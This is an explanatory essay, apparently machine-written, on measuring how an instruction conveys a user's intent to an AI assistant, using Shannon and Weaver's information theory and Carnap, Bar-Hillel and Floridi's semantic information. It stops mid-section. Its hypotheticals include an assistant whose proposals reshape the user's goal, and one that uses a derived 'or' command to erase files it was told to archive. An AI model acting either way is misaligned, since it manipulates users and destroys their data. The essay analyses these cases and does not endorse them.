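# Conveying human intent to AI as a problem of semantic information

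## Bits, meaning and conduct

Conveying intent to an AI system means getting it to do what a person wants by sending it a message, usually a few words of ordinary language. The person's intent is everything they want done, including conditions they never state, so it nearly always contains more than the message. The system has to fill in the rest from context or by guessing, and then it acts, sometimes irreversibly. Information theory, which grew out of work on telephones and telegraphs in the 1940s, measures how far a message narrows down a set of possibilities. Later theories try to measure what a message means, or how valuable it is to someone who has to act on it.

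A small case makes the quantities easier to follow. An assistant looks after a company's files, and a user types "Clear out the old reports". Suppose that sixteen requests were equally likely before the sentence arrived, and that four yes/no matters tell them apart:

- whether the user means reports or invoices
- whether a file counts as old because of its date or because a newer version has superseded it
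- whether to include drafts
- whether to erase the files or move them to an archive

The sentence settles the first matter but leaves three open. "Old" fits both readings of the second, "clear out" can mean either erase or archive, and drafts are not mentioned. Eight possible requests therefore remain. The example is artificial because real requests are not equally likely and the assistant has no list of them.

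### From source to destination

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) divided a communication system into five parts. An information source produces a message. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, as a telephone turns sound pressure into electric current. A channel carries the signal, and noise may alter it on the way. A receiver reconstructs the message from the signal, and the destination is the person or thing the message is for. When a user types an instruction to an AI model, the user is the source, the keyboard and its software are the transmitter, a network is the channel, the software that restores the text at the far end is the receiver, and the model is the destination.

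Shannon's mathematics starts from the fact that each message is selected from a set of possible messages. Engineers must design the system before they know which message someone will send, so it has to handle all of them. The design doesn't depend on whether the messages mean anything, and he called the semantic aspects "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

The chain also fits an instruction in a second way, which matters more for intent. Here the sixteen requests are the set and the sentence is the signal. The user acts as the transmitter by choosing the words, and the system acts as the receiver by reading them. Shao, Cao and Gündüz (2022), in *A Theory of Semantic Communication*, describe prompting a language model in roughly these terms: the person cannot change the model's decoder, so they have to adapt their own encoding to it. The mathematics carries over as long as there is a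 set of possible intents and a probability for each. That is a lot to assume, because nobody has counted the things a user might want the way a telegraph company could count its signals.

### Counting in bits

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely alternatives holds. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits. In the university lecture notes *CS5275 Lecture 8*, Scarlett (2025) motivates the logarithm by listing properties a measure of information should have, above all that the information from two independent events should equal the sum of the information from each.

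**Entropy** is the average of this quantity over all the possibilities, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), and it measures uncertainty. For sixteen equally likely requests it is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. One of Shannon's example sources emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the code 0, 10, 110, 111 has that average length.

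Entropy does not depend on what the alternatives are. The mathematician Warren Weaver (1949), in his influential commentary *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gives the example of a choice between two messages, the King James Bible and the word "Yes". That choice is one bit. "Drafts or no drafts" and "erase or archive" are also one bit each, although a wrong guess about the second could destroy the company's records.

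**Mutual information** is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing from learning another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The user's sentence reduces the uncertainty about the request from 4 bits to 3, so it conveys 1 bit.

Shannon called the remainder the equivocation, and used an example to show why it should be subtracted. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The recipient does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second, so the channel conveys 919 bits a second even though 990 digits arrive correctly. If the output had nothing to do with the input, half the digits would still be right by chance, and counting correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits a second for a channel that conveys nothing. Similarly, an assistant that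 flips a coin for each of the three open matters will get one and a half of them right on average, but the sentence will still have conveyed only one bit.

The equivocation is also the capacity that a second, error-free channel needs to correct the message, leaving at most an arbitrarily small fraction of errors. For the file assistant, that is three bits, or three yes/no answers from the user.

**Channel capacity** is the most mutual information a channel can carry per use, whatever source feeds it. The channel that flips one digit in a hundred has a capacity of about 0.92 bits per digit. A sender can reduce errors by adding redundancy. In Scarlett's illustration, a weather station sends one of sixteen readings as four binary digits, each of which flips with probability 0.1, and all four arrive intact 65.6% of the time. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority raises this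 to about 89% but triples the message's length. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, so near-perfect reliability does not require endless repetition and a rate close to zero. Above capacity, no code can bring the equivocation below the amount by which the rate exceeds capacity.

**KL divergence**, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), is the average number of extra bits per symbol that a code uses when it is designed for distribution Q but the source follows P. A code that treats the letters of the four-letter source above as equally likely uses 2 bits per letter instead of 1.75, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. For an assistant, Q corresponds to its prior, the probabilities it gives to possible intents before the message arrives.

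The last of the basic results is the **data processing inequality**. If X affects Z only by way of Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof that Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, give is short. The information that Y and Z together hold about X splits up in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The final term is zero, because once Y is known Z has no further connection with X. The second term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

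Let X be the user's intent, Y the sentence and Z the assistant's action. The sentence carries one bit about the intent, so the action carries at most one bit about it, however capable the model is. This limit holds only if the sentence is the assistant's only evidence of the intent. If the assistant can also read last month's emails, or has a record of how this user tidied up in the spring, the inequality applies to the sentence and that evidence taken together. Fano's inequality, from the same chapter of *Elements of Information Theory*, converts missing bits into a minimum error rate. With three of the four bits missing, any guess at the whole request must be wrong at least half the time. The bound is loose in this example, where the true minimum is seven times in eight.

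### Three levels

Weaver's essay reached most of its readers in a book, Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), which printed it together with the 1948 paper. The essay separates three problems of communication, and each has a counterpart in instructing an AI:

| Level | Question in the essay | For the file assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A, technical | "How accurately can the symbols of communication be transmitted?" | Did the words arrive as the user typed them? |
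| B, semantic | "How precisely do the transmitted symbols convey the desired meaning?" | Did the assistant take the words as the user meant them? |
| C, effectiveness | "How effectively does the received meaning affect conduct in the desired way?" | Did the right files end up in the right place? |

Communication can succeed at one level and fail at another. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a farmer says that the apple looks good and a grandchild thinks of the phone, misunderstanding the meaning even though every symbol arrived correctly. In another, Bob says that Carol "does not like" carrots, Ted passes on that Carol "dislikes" them, and Alice gets the right meaning even though the symbols have changed. The same happens when a user types "Claer out the old reprots" and the system understands the request despite the misspellings. Level C can also fail by itself, when a system understands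 the request but does something else.

Weaver argued that level A matters beyond engineering because levels B and C can use only the accuracy that level A makes possible, so any limits at level A "necessarily apply" to the other two. This claim is sound for total information, and the data processing inequality is a precise version of it. It needs more care when applied to errors, since Ted's rewording was an error at level A but did no harm at level B.

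The limit rarely matters for typed instructions. Scarlett puts the information content of English at about 1.34 bits per character, so the 25-character sentence "Clear out the old reports" would carry a little over 33 bits, all of which an ordinary network delivers. Four bits would be enough to pick one request out of sixteen, but nearly all of the 33 distinguish this sentence from everything else a person might type, and only one bears on the four matters. This user would therefore benefit from adding a few words, not from a better connection.

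Weaver also made a larger claim, that the theory of level A is to a significant degree a theory of levels B and C as well. This claim has weaker support. His main argument is that the theory applies to any kind of symbol, whether letters, musical notes or pictures. But it is that general because it ignores what the symbols mean, so its generality is weak evidence that it covers meaning. Weaver also proposed additions to the five-part diagram, which he expected to be minor. A "semantic receiver" between the ordinary receiver and the destination would decode the message a second time, fitting its meaning to what the audience can take in. "Semantic noise" would enter between the source and the transmitter, and would cover distortions of meaning that the source does not intend and the destination cannot avoid. He also suggested considering the "capacity of the audience". Overloading a channel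 causes errors throughout the message, and Weaver guessed that overloading an audience similarly causes general confusion, rather than just the loss of the excess.

These ideas apply readily to AI. A language model interpreting a prompt is a kind of semantic receiver. If everyone in a company uses "old" to mean "superseded", an outside assistant that goes by the date misreads the word because of semantic noise. A prompt with two hundred rules might well exceed the capacity of its audience. But Weaver offered all three ideas as analogies, and his essay gives no formula for them and no way to measure them.

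The essay is more useful on how hard it is to check for understanding. If Mr. Y asks Mr. X "Do you now understand me?" and Mr. X says "Certainly, I do", Mr. X may not have understood the question. A footnote describes the horses of Elberfeld, which were famous for their arithmetic until a critic said they were only reacting to movements of their trainer's head. When their owner asked the horses whether they could see such small movements, they spelled out an emphatic "No", which could itself have been a reaction to those movements. An assistant's reply of "Understood, clearing out the old reports" is similarly weak evidence that it understood. Weaver thought explanations could reduce this difficulty to a tolerable size but never remove it.

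Level C also involves value judgments. Weaver noted that "success" and "desired" have no useful meaning without them. Suppose all four bits reach the assistant and it erases exactly the files the user had in mind, but the law required the company to keep them. Whether the instruction succeeded depends on whether the user's, the employer's or the regulator's wishes count, which entropy and capacity don't determine.

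### Ambiguous and underspecified instructions

The three bits are missing for different reasons. An instruction is ambiguous when its words allow more than one reading, and underspecified when it leaves out something that the right action depends on. Here, "old" and "clear out" are ambiguous, and the instruction is underspecified about drafts. Each gap counts as one bit, whichever kind it is.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a test of whether language models can pick the right clarifying question, places ambiguity and underspecification at different stages. A system first has to turn a request into a definite problem, with variables, constraints on them and a target to solve for, and then solve it. Ambiguity arises at the first stage, when one request yields several possible problems, and underspecification at the second, when there is a single problem but it lacks a value. In the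 paper's example of underspecification, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The question is clear, but it can't be answered without knowing how many she started with.

The second fault, a missing value, is harder to notice, according to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who looks can find competing readings in the request, but nothing there shows that a value is missing. A model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer with full confidence. In a longer conversation, the assumption then affects every later turn, and the user may find out only from the final answer, if at all.

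Huang and colleagues use "underspecified" more narrowly, for requests where the user's intent is clear but facts about the case are missing. The drafts fall outside that definition, because the assistant can see them in the folder but doesn't know what the user wants done with them. The wider sense is more useful for instructions, because either kind of gap can lead the assistant to put the wrong files in the bin.

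Ambiguity and underspecification are also harder to separate here than with Janet's eggs, since someone could argue that the question is whether the word "report" covers drafts. There is still a practical difference, because a system can discover that "old" has two readings by examining the sentence, but it has to look at the folder and think about the job to discover the question about drafts. The user may well never have thought about drafts.

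## Whether there is a definite intent to send

If the user has never thought about drafts, the count of four bits is in doubt, because it assumes the user decided what to do about them and didn't say. Shannon's theory starts from a set of possible messages with known probabilities. Weaver's illustration was a man picking one of a set of standard birthday telegrams. The telegraph company has a list of the greetings, and the man chooses one before the clerk sends anything. It isn't obvious that someone typing "Clear out the old reports" has a list of possible intents to choose from, or has chosen one before typing.

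### What to count as the message

The sixteen requests were just one way to divide up what the user might want. The message could also be an action, a policy, a plan, a reward function, or a standard the user will use to judge the result. To compare these, suppose the folder holds ten files and the assistant can keep, archive or erase each one. Suppose also that four features matter: whether a file is a report or an invoice, whether it is past a certain date, whether a newer version has replaced it, and whether it is a draft. These features give sixteen kinds of file, which are unrelated to the sixteen requests.

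| What the message is | Alternatives | Bits, if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| One of the original requests | 16 | 4 |
| An action: what happens to each of the ten files | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 15.8 |
| A policy: one fixed treatment for each kind of file | 3¹⁶, about 43 million | 25.4 |
| A plan: what happens to each file, and in what order | 10! × 3¹⁰, about 214 billion | 37.6 |
| A reward function: which treatments are best for each kind of file | 7¹⁶, about 33 trillion | 44.9 |
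| A standard: which of the 59,049 results the user would accept | 2⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹ | 59,049 |

Rewards are real numbers, so there are infinitely many reward functions, but the table's reward row counts two as the same if they make the same actions best. A Markov reward function scores each step without regard to earlier history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that such a function can make a set of policies optimal if and only if the set can be specified by listing one or more best actions for every situation. With three actions, there are seven possible lists for each kind of file.

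A Markov reward cannot express some ordinary wishes. The paper's example is "always go in the same direction", and a user could easily say something similar, such as that an assistant may either archive or erase some files, as long as it treats them all alike. A Markov reward would have to make archiving and erasing equally good for every file, so an assistant that archived half and erased the rest would score just as well as one that treated them all alike.

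*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the task a designer has in mind from the reward function written to convey it. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of the sequences of situations and actions that policies produce. The paper proves that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. In the file example, specifying an arbitrary set of acceptable policies could take 43 million bits, compared with 45 for the reward function. A designer who writes a reward may therefore lose most of the distinctions before sending anything.

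*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes another such failure. Two policies that behave identically in every situation they reach get the same value, even if they would differ elsewhere. If two assistants never come across any tax records, a reward therefore cannot favour one that would have spared them over one that would have erased them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows a different weakness in pass/fail conditions written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually this happens". These conditions can sort fixed policies in a predictable environment into only two classes, which is too few for a user who would like the reports archived, would accept keeping them, and would be horrified to lose them.

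The figures in the table are maxima because they assume that every alternative is equally likely. If the user always wants one of the sixteen requests, each request corresponds to a different policy, so the policy also carries 4 bits. The action may carry fewer. In a folder with no drafts, requests that differ only about drafts lead to the same action, so the action carries 3 bits. The sentence conveys one bit in both cases, so two bits are missing if the user wants this folder cleared today, and three if they want the same done every month.

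Researchers who model assistance formally have also had to choose an alphabet, in this case a set of possible goals. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so specifying one would take roughly 1,330 bits if all were equally likely. Earlier experiments had around ten or fewer reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) presents the framework as one in which the human knows the objective from the start and both players know the initial probabilities of situations and goals. The goal therefore still comes from a set fixed in advance, as the message did in the telegram office.

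### Whether the user has already chosen

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and distinguished three reasons why a request may leave a detail open. For the drafts, the number of missing bits depends on the reason. If the user doesn't care what happens to them, no bit is missing, because either treatment will do. If the user wants the drafts kept but hasn't said so, one bit is missing. If the user has no view yet but would object on seeing certain drafts in the bin, the user doesn't have the bit either, and asking them to be more explicit won't produce it.

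This last, "indeterminate" type of intent and the don't-care type together made up a large part of what the reviewed systems handle. This is weak evidence of how common the two types are among users. Ram and colleagues coded what each design assumes about users' intent, because a paper about a system doesn't show what its users had in mind. They also included only open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and people probably have firmer views when clearing out a folder than when starting a poem.

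Psychologists had evidence of unsettled preferences long before AI assistants existed. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of it, including an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but about 88% set a higher selling price for the riskier bet, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one.

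The economists David Grether and Plott set out to discredit this result with an experiment that addressed thirteen possible objections, but they still found the reversals. The reversals also occur outside gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives.

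If a person ranks options one way when choosing and the opposite way when pricing, it is hard to say which order a message about their preferences should encode. Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, and quotes a baseball umpire on balls and strikes: "They ain't nothing till I call them." His claim concerns options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Two later studies eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but we can't tell from this result whether the markets uncovered a preference or trained one into people.

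A constructed preference may not last, either. Simon (2008) reports that preference shifts that arose during a decision had disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An assistant that treats last month's choice about drafts as a standing rule could be following a preference the user no longer has.

### Intent formed while working with a model

Older software rarely had to handle users without a definite intent, because a user who clicks "Bold" has already decided to make the text bold. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, note that interface research mostly assumed that users had already formed an intention. A prompt box leaves users to form it themselves. They call the distance between a person's initial intentions and an effective prompt the "gulf of envisioning", and trace it to three kinds of uncertainty: what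 to ask for, how to word the request, and what sort of answer will come back. Only the first concerns intent. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often each occurs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf as a core challenge, but describes it as a distance between what users intend and what they type, which seems to assume that the intention already exists.

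Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people changing their standards as they judged a model's outputs. Nine practitioners used a tool for building automatic checks on a model that extracted named entities from 100 tweets. They marked outputs good or bad while the tool looked for checks that agreed with their marks. Two participants at first failed any output containing something that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another came to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

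The researchers called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes those criteria. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The study is small, and the researchers chose the task, so participants had little reason to arrive with firm views. Even so, the result is a problem for the last row of the table, because if the standard depends on which outputs a person sees, it can't be a message that existed before the first output.

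*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own problems, running more than 2,300 experiments in three months. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program and scores the results with a function the user supplies. Users rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One put little thought into the initial description because they "thought it would be easier to see what it guessed" and then correct it. The paper uses the term "intentmaking" for working out a goal by running the system.

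Much of what they describe, though, is a fixed goal with a changing specification. In one exchange, a mathematician wants to cover a set of points with fewer hyperplanes. That goal stays the same while they discuss giving partial credit, so that the score shows when the search is getting close. Users also had to close loopholes, as when the system created a new type of list with a different meaning of "length". The users hadn't thought to forbid that, but nobody would say they were undecided about it.

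*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a training method. Its simulated user's requirements form a tree from vague to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. The simulated user can state only the requirements it has discovered, and it discovers more when the model asks about them directly or produces something that fits them. Training rewards the model for each discovery. In a test with 75 people on writing tasks, 84% of those using the trained model rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with a special prompt. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

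The researchers build the tree from a finished story, article or drawing, so it exists before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model "discovery rather than construction". They assume that users add requirements without abandoning any, and in support they found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. But a person who accepted the first decent suggestion and kept it wouldn't reverse either, so the low figure can't show that the preference existed before the conversation.

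Ram and colleagues think that in some designs there was no definite intent to send. Where a system offers candidates and the user picks one, they write, "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." They also warn that with repeated use, people may come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. Sarkar (2024), in *Intention Is All You Need*, similarly argues that generative AI does not convey intentions neutrally, citing studies in which it made people's intentions more alike.

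### Treating the unformed goal as a random variable

An information theorist has a reply to all this. Uncertainty is what the theory is for, and it makes no difference whether the person who is uncertain is the receiver or the sender. Let G be the goal the user will eventually settle on, U their present idea of it, and M the message. If the goal affects the message only by way of the user's present idea, the data processing inequality gives

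I(G;M) ≤ I(G;U)

A user who has settled three of the four matters, and has no leaning either way on drafts, holds three bits about G, so no wording can convey a fourth. In this model, a trial run can help. Once the assistant lists the drafts it would erase, the user can form a view and send the missing bit.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that a rater who picks answer A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can measure and defensibly train a model on. But the researchers argue that the same statistics can come from someone with no preference at all, or from the order in which the answers appeared. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts depend on who is counted, but it doesn't prove that the removed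 raters had no views, since they may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

The reply works as long as G has a fixed joint distribution with the messages, but it fails when the assistant's behaviour changes G. Suppose the user has no preference between erasing and archiving and sends nothing about it. The assistant picks one by coin flip, proposes it and carries it out, and nine times in ten the user comes to want whatever it proposed. The mutual information between the assistant's action and the user's final goal is then about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether the assistant learned what the user wanted or talked the user into it.

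Enlarging G to record what the user would settle on after each possible proposal gives it a fixed distribution again. But if the user would accept either erasing or archiving, whichever the assistant offered, the assistant wouldn't know which to offer even if it knew G completely. The user might also look through the trial run and realise that the auditors need two of the reports. This is a fifth question that nobody listed, so the original four bits included no uncertainty about it. Adding "something else" as an alternative would give it a probability, but the assistant still wouldn't know what to do.

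Anyone measuring how well an instruction conveyed intent therefore has to specify when that intent existed. If the intent is what the user had decided when they pressed Enter, the drafts are not part of it. If it is the user's verdict on the finished job, it includes the drafts and anything the assistant persuaded the user of during the work. For the file assistant, the earlier moment seems the better choice, provided that the assistant leaves the decision about the drafts to the user instead of erasing them.

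## Measuring an instruction by what it rules out

The count of four bits came from a list of possible requests. The meaning of "Clear out the old reports" mattered only for deciding which requests to cross off. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) builds a theory on the same idea, that a statement is informative because it rules out possibilities, and is more informative the more it rules out.

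### Two measures of content

The theory applies to a small artificial language, with names for a fixed number of things and words for a fixed number of yes/no properties. A state description specifies which properties each thing has, so it describes one complete way the world could be. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Six yes/no facts give 2⁶, or 64, state descriptions. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman fits four of them, and its content is the sixty it rules out.

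To turn content into a number, the theory needs a probability for each state description. Let p(s) be the total probability of those in which sentence s is true. Then

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

The first measure is the total probability of the possibilities that the sentence rules out. The second expresses the same exclusion in bits.

The file job has four yes/no properties and therefore sixteen state descriptions, one for each possible request. For the moment, let us treat an instruction as a statement about what the user wants. If all sixteen are equally likely, the two measures come out as follows:

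| Instruction | Requests left | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Archive or erase the files" | 16 | 0 | 0 bits |
| "Clear out the old reports" | 8 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "Archive all reports past the date, but not drafts" | 1 | 15/16 | 4 bits |
| "Archive the old reports and also erase them instead" | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The translation in the second row is somewhat loose. The artificial language has no ambiguous words, so we have to translate "old" as "past the date or superseded", which excludes nothing. But a user who has one of these meanings in mind isn't claiming that either could apply.

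Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures because their intuitions about a single one conflicted. Suppose the user reveals the four answers one at a time. The first answer has a cont of 1/2, the second adds 1/4, the third 1/8 and the fourth 1/16. Each answer adds one bit of inf, which seems right because no answer makes any other more or less likely. But it also seems right that two sentences together can't convey more than the sum of what each conveys, and inf breaks this rule. Two hints might each leave eight requests open, with only one request that fits both. Each hint alone gives one bit, and the pair gives four. The cont of two sentences together never exceeds the sum of their separate conts. It equals that sum exactly when the sentences exclude no possibility in common, whereas inf adds up when the sentences are probabilistically independent.

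The formula for inf is the same as Shannon's log₂(1/p), and its average over the sixteen full specifications is the 4 bits of entropy. But Shannon's probabilities describe how often a source sends each message, while Carnap and Bar-Hillel's are logical probabilities, which come from the structure of the language and a rule for spreading belief over its state descriptions.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel deliberately left the speaker out of their theory. They left Weaver's semantic problem, whether the receiver takes the words as the sender meant them, to a later theory of how people use language. They imagined an ideal receiver with a perfect memory who instantly sees every logical consequence of what it knows. For such a receiver, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, and "archive file 17 × 19" is exactly as informative as "archive file 323". A person or an AI model can miscalculate the product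 and archive the wrong file when given the first instruction, but still follow the second correctly.

### Contradictions and truth

The last row of the table looks absurd because an instruction to do two incompatible things gets the highest possible score, yet gives the assistant no usable guidance. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result. Information in their sense doesn't have to be true, and they described a self-contradictory sentence as "too informative to be true".

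This is awkward in practice because long documents often contain conflicts. *Towards a Theory of Semantic Communication*, by Bao, Basu and colleagues, points out that adding one small inconsistency to a large knowledge base makes all of it maximally informative, and that adding a second makes no difference. By the same reasoning, a prompt with two hundred rules, two of which conflict, would convey infinitely many bits, even though its writer would do better to delete one of the conflicting rules.

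The philosopher Luciano Floridi concluded that the theory had gone wrong by ignoring truth. In 2004, Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, proposed that false information is not information at all, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. The theory compares a statement with the actual situation and assigns it a distance Θ between −1 and 1:

- A true and completely precise statement has Θ = 0.
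- A true but vague statement has a positive Θ, equal to the share of possible situations it fits. A tautology fits them all, so it has Θ = 1.
- A false statement has a negative Θ. For a complete description, its size is the share of the individual claims that are wrong. A contradiction has Θ = −1.

The degree of informativeness is 1 − Θ². Tautologies and contradictions both score zero, so the paradox disappears. If we take the user's actual wish as the situation, "Clear out the old reports" is true and fits eight of the sixteen cases, so Θ = 1/2 and it scores 0.75. A correct full specification scores 1. A full specification with one of its four answers wrong has Θ = −1/4 and scores 0.94, well above the vague but true sentence.

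With one of four answers wrong, the score is 0.94 whichever answer it is. Floridi accepts that a near miss can be more useful than a vague truth, but if the wrong answer is "erase" where the user wanted "archive", following the near miss would destroy the reports. Floridi also wanted the first departures from the truth to lower the score most, yet because of the squaring, the first of four mistakes lowers it by 0.06 and the fourth by 0.44. A second measure, which Floridi obtains by integrating the first, does lower the score most for the first departures, but the paper works it out only for true statements.

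There is a good case against requiring information to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "There will be between 100 and 200 people" is true, but any caterer would rather have the first. Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, collects further objections. Fetzer argued that false theories such as phlogiston have been scientifically productive. Scarantino and Piccinini argued that misinformation plays a real role in animal cognition, so a theory that excludes it is of little use to biology. Floridi replies that a falsehood can be informative without being information. Medeiros considers this distinction too unstable to support Floridi's defence.

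Frické, Cevolani and D'Alfonso use theories of truthlikeness, which measure information by how close a statement comes to the whole truth about a subject. This also avoids the paradox, but a false statement can still carry information, sometimes more than its true negation. If the number of guests is close to 201 but not exactly 201, the caterer learns roughly how many to expect from the false statement "There will be 201 people", and almost nothing from the true statement "There will not be 201 people".

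Requiring truth has a more basic drawback for a system receiving an instruction, because the system has to decide how far the message narrows its options before it can find out whether the message is right. A truth-neutral measure can work at that stage. Floridi's measure and the truthlikeness measures are better suited to scoring the message once someone knows the answer.

### Commands are neither true nor false

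Carnap and Bar-Hillel restricted their theory to declarative sentences, so it does not cover the command "Clear out the old reports." Treating the command as a statement about the user's wishes has hidden this problem.

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised the general difficulty in the 1930s. Logicians define a valid inference as one that cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Commands are neither true nor false, so by this definition nothing can follow from a command. Yet "Keep this promise" seems to follow from "Keep your promises" and "This is one of your promises". Jørgensen's dilemma is that either the definition is too narrow or this kind of reasoning, which everyone uses, is not inference.

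A common solution is to replace truth with satisfaction. A command's satisfaction conditions are the outcomes that would count as obeying it. Command A follows from command B if every outcome that satisfies B also satisfies A. For example, "Archive the June reports" follows from "Archive all the reports".

Cont and inf carry over easily to commands. The state descriptions describe sixteen ways of doing the job instead of sixteen possible wishes, and "Clear out the old reports" still excludes half of them. But p(s) now means the probability that the assistant would satisfy the command without having heard it. An assistant that picked one of the sixteen ways at random would comply with the full specification one time in sixteen, so inf is 4 bits. If the assistant always archives files unless told otherwise, "archive them" excludes nothing it would have done, so inf is zero, though the user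 may still have been right to say it.

Even the infinite score for contradictions makes more sense here. A contradictory command is as strict as a command can be, because no outcome satisfies it. But the assistant still doesn't know what to do, so a command's strictness doesn't measure how much guidance it gives.

Floridi's measure fares worse because it needs an actual situation to compare the message with, and when the user sends an instruction, the job hasn't been done yet. If we use the finished job as the benchmark, a command becomes "true" when the assistant obeys it, so an assistant could deprive an instruction of its information by ignoring it. The user's intent is a more sensible benchmark, but it is what the assistant is trying to find out. Bao and colleagues similarly object that Floridi's and D'Alfonso's methods both need a reference statement that is assumed to be true, so they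 measure how similar two sentences are rather than how much uncertainty a message removes. Similarity can still be useful in an experiment where the researchers wrote down the intent beforehand and want to score how close an instruction came to it.

Judging what a command entails by what satisfies it also leads to a paradox, which the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941. Every outcome that satisfies "Post the letter" also satisfies "Post the letter or burn it", so the second command follows from the first. By the same logic, "Archive them" entails "Archive them or erase them". An assistant that drew this conclusion and erased the files could claim to have obeyed a command that follows from the user's.

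One defence is that the original command remains in force. The assistant may derive the weaker command, but erasing the files still violates the stronger one. This preserves the logic, and it is enough if the system always keeps track of the original instruction. It is less reassuring if the system passes a derived instruction to another system that never saw the original.

The defence also doesn't explain what people usually mean by "or" in a command. If a colleague reports that someone archived or erased the files, we gather that the colleague doesn't know which, but if a user says "archive or erase them", the assistant gathers that it may choose. In the table, this instruction has zero bits because every way of doing the job involves one or the other. Saying nothing also has zero bits, but then the assistant wouldn't know whether it may erase the files, whereas the instruction permits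 it.

We can fix this by making the state descriptions describe the user's possible wishes instead of the two treatments. There are three: only archiving will do, only erasing will do, or either will do. "Archive them" now picks out the first wish and "archive or erase them, as you like" the third. Neither instruction entails the other, and each carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits if the three wishes are equally likely. This requires a much bigger language. If the user might accept any combination of the sixteen ways of doing the job, there are 2¹⁶ − 1, or 65,535, possible wishes to distinguish, excluding the one that accepts nothing.

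### Logic in communication engineering

Engineers returned to the logical approach once machines began exchanging statements they could reason with. In their 2011 report, Bao and colleagues replaced the count of state descriptions with a probability distribution over possible worlds, so the measure reflects how common things are, not just how many combinations the language allows. They compare "Rex is not a tyrannosaurus" with "Rex is not a dog". The first sentence has less semantic information, even though "tyrannosaurus" is the rarer word, because hardly anything called Rex is a tyrannosaurus.

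They also worked out the effect of background knowledge shared by sender and receiver. Answering two yes/no questions normally takes 2 bits. Suppose the questions are whether to include drafts and whether to archive or erase, and both parties know that the company always archives if drafts are included. This rules out one of the four combinations, and the remaining three need only 1.585 bits, 21% less.

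Their first theorem relates the messages X to the worlds W that they describe:

H(X) = H(W) + H(X|W) − H(W|X)

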